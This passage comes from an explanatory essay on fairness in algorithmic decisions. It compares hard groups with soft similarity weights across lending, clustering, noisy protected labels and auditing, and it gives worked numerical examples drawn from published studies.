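The person at 0 is 1.85 times as likely as the person at 0.5 to draw the stand-in at 0. The logarithm of 1.85 is 0.61, but the condition allows only 0.5. As with iFair's softmax, the limit doubles because Z can also differ between the two people. Replacing d with d/2 in the exponent restores the original limit, and the logarithm in the example falls to 0.32. The total variation version of the condition holds even without this change, since the two people's chances are 0.23 apart on that measure, less than half of the distance between them.

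The vendor's loss is the average distance between a person and the stand-in. Unlike the linear program, the mechanism comes with a guarantee that this loss stays below a constant however many people there are, provided that no two people are too close together and the population has a small doubling dimension. The doubling dimension is the smallest k for which 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball in the population. It grows with the number of independent ways in which people can differ.

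Suppose 1,001 people stand in a line, 1 unit apart. A stand-in drawn uniformly at random would be about 333 units away on average, while the exponential mechanism's stand-in is about 0.85 units away, or 1.9 with the corrected exponent. With the exponential mechanism, the vendor learns roughly where each person stands, and neighbours remain hard to tell apart. But the constant in the bound is larger than 1, so the bound holds trivially for a metric whose largest distance is 1.

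The loss also rises with the dimension. The upper bound on the loss grows exponentially with the dimension, and Dwork and colleagues proved that for some populations every mapping that satisfies the ratio version loses an amount at least proportional to the dimension. They left the gap between the two bounds open. An applicant whose record has dozens of unrelated columns could therefore be given a stand-in who resembles her very little.

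Populations with near-duplicates violate the assumption that people are well separated. The data owner then picks representatives so that everyone is within ε of one, and gives each person the treatment of the nearest representative. This puts hard groups inside a soft mechanism and brings back a boundary. With ε at 0.05, two people who are 0.001 apart but have different representatives could be treated as differently as the condition allows for people 0.101 apart. The difference can't be larger, because the representatives must also satisfy the condition. Small hard groups are tolerable when neighbouring groups must receive similar treatment.

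### Similar in merit or in the same group

In *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, Liu, Usunier and colleagues (2023) use similarity scores to represent group membership instead of merit. They want to reduce inequality between groups when data on race, gender or religion is missing or illegal to collect. They rely on homophily, the tendency of people to befriend others like themselves. Two people who are close in a social network probably share some protected attributes, so the network can be used to estimate how similar each pair is without assigning anyone a group label.

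Individual fairness uses similarity to require similar outcomes for similar people, while Liu, Usunier and colleagues use it to spread good outcomes among dissimilar people. A lender that approved every member of one tight circle of friends and nobody outside it could satisfy the Lipschitz condition with network closeness as the metric, but inequality would be large by Liu et al.'s measure. Using the kind of similarity meant for one method in the other would work against the second method's purpose.

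The measure replaces each group's average with a personal average. Each person's average covers everyone's outcomes but gives more weight to people similar to them. The measure then computes the inequality among these personal averages, for example as the variance divided by twice the squared mean. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the result is the ordinary inequality between hard groups.

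Suppose two pairs of people have outcomes 1, 1 and 3, 3. With the pairs as hard groups, the averages are 1 and 3, the overall mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the inequality is 1/8, or 0.125. Now let people in different pairs have a similarity of 0.5, and people in the same pair a similarity of 1. Each person in the low pair then has a personal average of (1 + 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3)/3 = 1.67, and each person in the high pair has 2.33. The inequality between groups falls to 0.014, although nobody's outcome has changed.

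| Similarity between pairs | Personal averages | Inequality between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard groups) | 1.00 and 3.00 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 and 2.82 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 and 2.33 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 1.95 and 2.05 | 0.0003 |

The total inequality is still 0.125. Liu, Usunier and colleagues proved that the total always splits exactly into a between-group part and a within-group part, and soft similarity has moved most of it into the within-group part. A regulator used to figures from hard groups would read the between-group part, 0.014, as a minor gap.

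Hard groups can also hide a gap if the auditor draws them in the wrong place. If two groups each contain one person with outcome 1 and one with outcome 3, both groups average 2 and the measured inequality is zero. Soft similarity is more likely to catch gaps between groups that nobody thought to record, such as people with a particular combination of religion and occupation.

The smoothing also does less harm when a developer uses the measure as a training target. At a similarity of 0.5, the soft measure is always a ninth of the hard-group figure if the overall mean stays the same, so training that reduces it still narrows the gap. In proof-of-concept tests on classification, recommendation and the spread of information, the approach could reduce inequality between protected groups without using group labels. The approach depends on friendships following the groups that matter, but other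 attributes also affect who befriends whom.

### When group labels are uncertain

Sometimes a lender knows which groups it wants to protect but has only unreliable information about who belongs to them, such as a guess based on postcode. In this case, each person still belongs to exactly one group, and a soft weight is the probability that they belong to a particular group.

The easiest approach is to treat the guessed group labels as true. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, proved a limit on the resulting unfairness. If the labels are wrong for 20% of a group's members but the group's recorded share of the population is right, a model that meets a requirement on approval or error rates for the recorded group can miss it for the true group by up to 20 percentage points.

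Simply averaging with soft weights can give a misleading approval rate. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants from one neighbourhood belong to a protected group, and the lender approves 50 of the 100. If every applicant counts as 0.7 of a member, the group's calculated approval rate is 50%. The true rate could be anything from 29%, if all 30 non-members got loans, to 71%, if all 50 loans went to members.

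Wang and colleagues therefore let the weights depend on the decision as well as on the recorded group. They consider every set of weights that fits the known totals and require the model to be fair under the worst one. The totals come from a small separate dataset that has both the recorded and the true groups. The criterion comes from earlier work by Kallus and colleagues on auditing finished models, and Wang and colleagues turned it into a training method. They compare this method with distributionally robust optimisation, a more cautious method that requires fairness on every population within a fixed total variation distance of the recorded group.

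They tested both on the Adult data, grouped by race, and on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, grouped by education. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the group labels at random. Both robust methods met the fairness requirements for the true groups on average at every noise level, while a model trained as if the noisy labels were correct violated them increasingly as the noise grew. Both robust methods made more errors than that model, but the soft weights made fewer than the more conservative method.

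Most of this increase in error comes from not knowing the groups. With the true labels, enforcing fairness on Adult raised the error rate only from 14.5% to 14.6%. The test used group labels that were wrong equally often in every group. A guess based on postcode is probably wrong more often for people who live where few others share their background, and the guarantee then depends on whether the separate dataset reflects this difference.

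### Quotas in hard clusters

In Dwork and colleagues' advertising example, a company sorts customers for a bank. If such a company puts only women in one cluster, the bank can treat women differently without recording anyone's gender. Chierichetti and colleagues prevent this with a quota on balance. They define a cluster's balance as the size of its smaller protected group divided by the size of the larger, and a clustering's balance as the lowest balance of any of its clusters.

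Suppose a bank sorts six customers, three women with records at 0 and three men with records at 1, into two clusters. An ordinary algorithm makes one cluster of women and one of men, with a balance of 0. For a balance of 1, every cluster needs equal numbers of women and men, so one cluster gets two of each and the other gets one of each. The three women have identical records but are now split between two clusters, so the bank may show them different cards, and two identical people are treated as differently as possible.

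Chierichetti and colleagues build balanced clusters in two stages. When there are equal numbers of men and women, they first match each woman with a man so that the distances between partners are small, and call each pair a fairlet. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the fairlets, keeping each pair together, so every cluster has equal numbers of men and women.

The resulting clusters are less compact than unrestricted ones. If the aim is to minimise the largest distance from a person to a cluster centre, that distance is at most three times what the best balanced clusters achieve. If the aim is to minimise the total distance, the factor is about 3.7. With looser quotas, where a fairlet may hold three or more members of one group for each member of the other, finding the best fairlets is NP-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist.

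In four of six tests on bank customers, hospital patients and census records, ordinary algorithms produced clusters with a balance of 0 when the number of clusters was large. The fairlet method kept every cluster's balance at 0.5 or more, but with larger distances within clusters. *Fair Clustering with Clusterlets* (2025) reports that most work on fair clustering still relies on this kind of balance between two groups.

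Kar, Medya and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-Based Individual Fairness in k-Clustering*, try to protect individuals while keeping clusters hard. Two people count as similar if they match on at least a set share of their attributes, and each person's cluster must contain at least a set number of people similar to her. This is much weaker than equal treatment, because if the minimum is 6 and she has 100 similar people, the other 94 can be in different clusters.

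Even this weak requirement makes the problem very hard. Putting everyone in one cluster always satisfies it if any clustering does, but Kar and colleagues proved that deciding whether a better clustering exists is NP-complete, even with two possible centres. For general distances, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best unless P equals NP. In experiments, their randomised algorithm for special cases met the requirement for more than 85% of people.

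### Soft clusters with and without a constraint

Soft clustering makes the Lipschitz condition much easier to satisfy. Anderson, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Individual Fairness in Clustering*, choose cluster centres with an ordinary clustering algorithm, then give each person a probability of joining each cluster. They choose the probabilities that minimise the expected distance to the centres while keeping similar people's probabilities as close as the metric requires. With total variation distance, finding these probabilities is a linear program like that of Dwork and colleagues, with clusters as the outcomes. The resulting expected distance is at most a constant factor larger than that of the best fair solution. Kar and colleagues showed that such a guarantee is impossible in general for their hard version, although their fairness requirement is different.

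They also tested soft k-means, a standard method that gives each person softmax weights on the cluster centres and has no fairness requirement. They set its sharpness so that it had exactly the same loss as their own method. For the strict test, they rescaled all distances so that the largest was 1 and compared each person with the 250 nearest others. For the loose test, they measured distances relative to each person's neighbourhood and allowed any difference in treatment outside it.

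| Data | Strict test, 4 clusters | Strict test, 10 clusters | Loose test, 4 clusters | Loose test, 10 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 88% | 99% | 4% | 8% |
| Credit card | 61% | 85% | 6% | 6% |
| Census 1990 | 25% | 50% | 7% | 11% |

The figures are the shares of fairness constraints that soft k-means violated; Anderson and colleagues' method violated none. Since both methods assign people softly and have the same clustering cost, the difference comes from the fairness constraint. The shares don't measure the size of the violations, so exceeding a limit by a hundredth of a point counts the same as exceeding it by fifty points.

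It is also harder to limit how quickly the weights change in soft k-means than in iFair's softmax, because soft k-means uses squared distances. With two centres a distance L apart and a sharpness of β, the steepest slope of the weights is βL/2. This slope grows as the centres move apart, so no fixed β keeps it below a given limit for every dataset.

On the same tests, an earlier method that enforces only group representation in every cluster violated at least 25% of the individual constraints when there were four or more clusters, and the share rose with the number of clusters.

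Individual fairness worsened the clustering more than group fairness did here. The best individually fair solutions had a k-means objective up to 1.5 times that of ordinary hard k-means, compared with at most 1.15 times for the earlier quota method. Anderson and colleagues also combined quotas with individual fairness, but enforced individual fairness only within each protected group, because enforcing both across the whole population can force everyone towards the same probabilities. Dwork and colleagues' fair affirmative action likewise enforces individual fairness only within groups.

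In *Fair Soft Clustering*, Kjærsgaard, Parviainen and colleagues (2024) extend quotas to soft clusters. They count each person towards a cluster's balance in proportion to that person's weight in it. They then cluster fairlets softly and give every member of a fairlet the same weights. On 500 records of diabetes patients, this guaranteed a balance of at least 0.62, using a version of the measure that compares each cluster with the whole population. The balance of an ordinary soft clustering fell to 0 when there were many clusters. The fair clusters fit the data less closely than the ordinary ones, and the gap grew with the number of clusters.

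These clusters are soft, but they don't satisfy the Lipschitz condition, because two women with identical records can get different weights if their fairlets have different centres. A man and a woman in the same fairlet also get identical weights, even if their records are far apart.

### What an auditor can check

Hard groups are easy to audit. An auditor can check a quota by counting the members of each protected group in each cluster, and can check an approval rate with four numbers. Someone who was put in the wrong group can contest it, and a court can decide whether she is right. With soft weights, an applicant might have to argue that her weight on the seventh of thirty prototypes should be 0.08 instead of 0.03, which is much harder.

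Hard groups fit badly with the Lipschitz condition, even when a lender uses lotteries. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three tiers by credit score and gives everyone in a tier the same chance of a loan. The difference in chances between neighbouring tiers can then be no larger than the distance between the closest two people on either side of the boundary. If that distance is 0.01 at both boundaries, neighbouring tiers can differ by at most 1 percentage point, and the top and bottom tiers by at most 2. A lender with many applicants can therefore keep its tiers and obey the rule only if every tier has nearly the same chance of a loan. Soft weights let the lender treat the strongest and weakest applicants very differently because the chance of a loan can change gradually between them.

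A soft rule can also be easy to audit if its formula is simple enough. Suppose each prototype has its own approval chance, and an applicant's chance is the average of these, weighted by iFair's softmax. Suppose also that the regulator's metric has the same form as iFair's distance, but with its own column weights. If every learned column weight is at most four times the regulator's, then the learned distance between two people is at most twice the regulator's, and their chances differ by no more than the regulator's distance. For iFair's version of COMPAS, the auditor would compare 431 pairs of weights. She wouldn't need to sample any defendants, and the result would also hold for people not yet in the system.

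iFair's training doesn't enforce this limit on the column weights, but a developer could add it as a constraint. It would cover only lenders that use the weighted average directly as the chance of a loan, not the models that Lahoti and colleagues trained on iFair's records.
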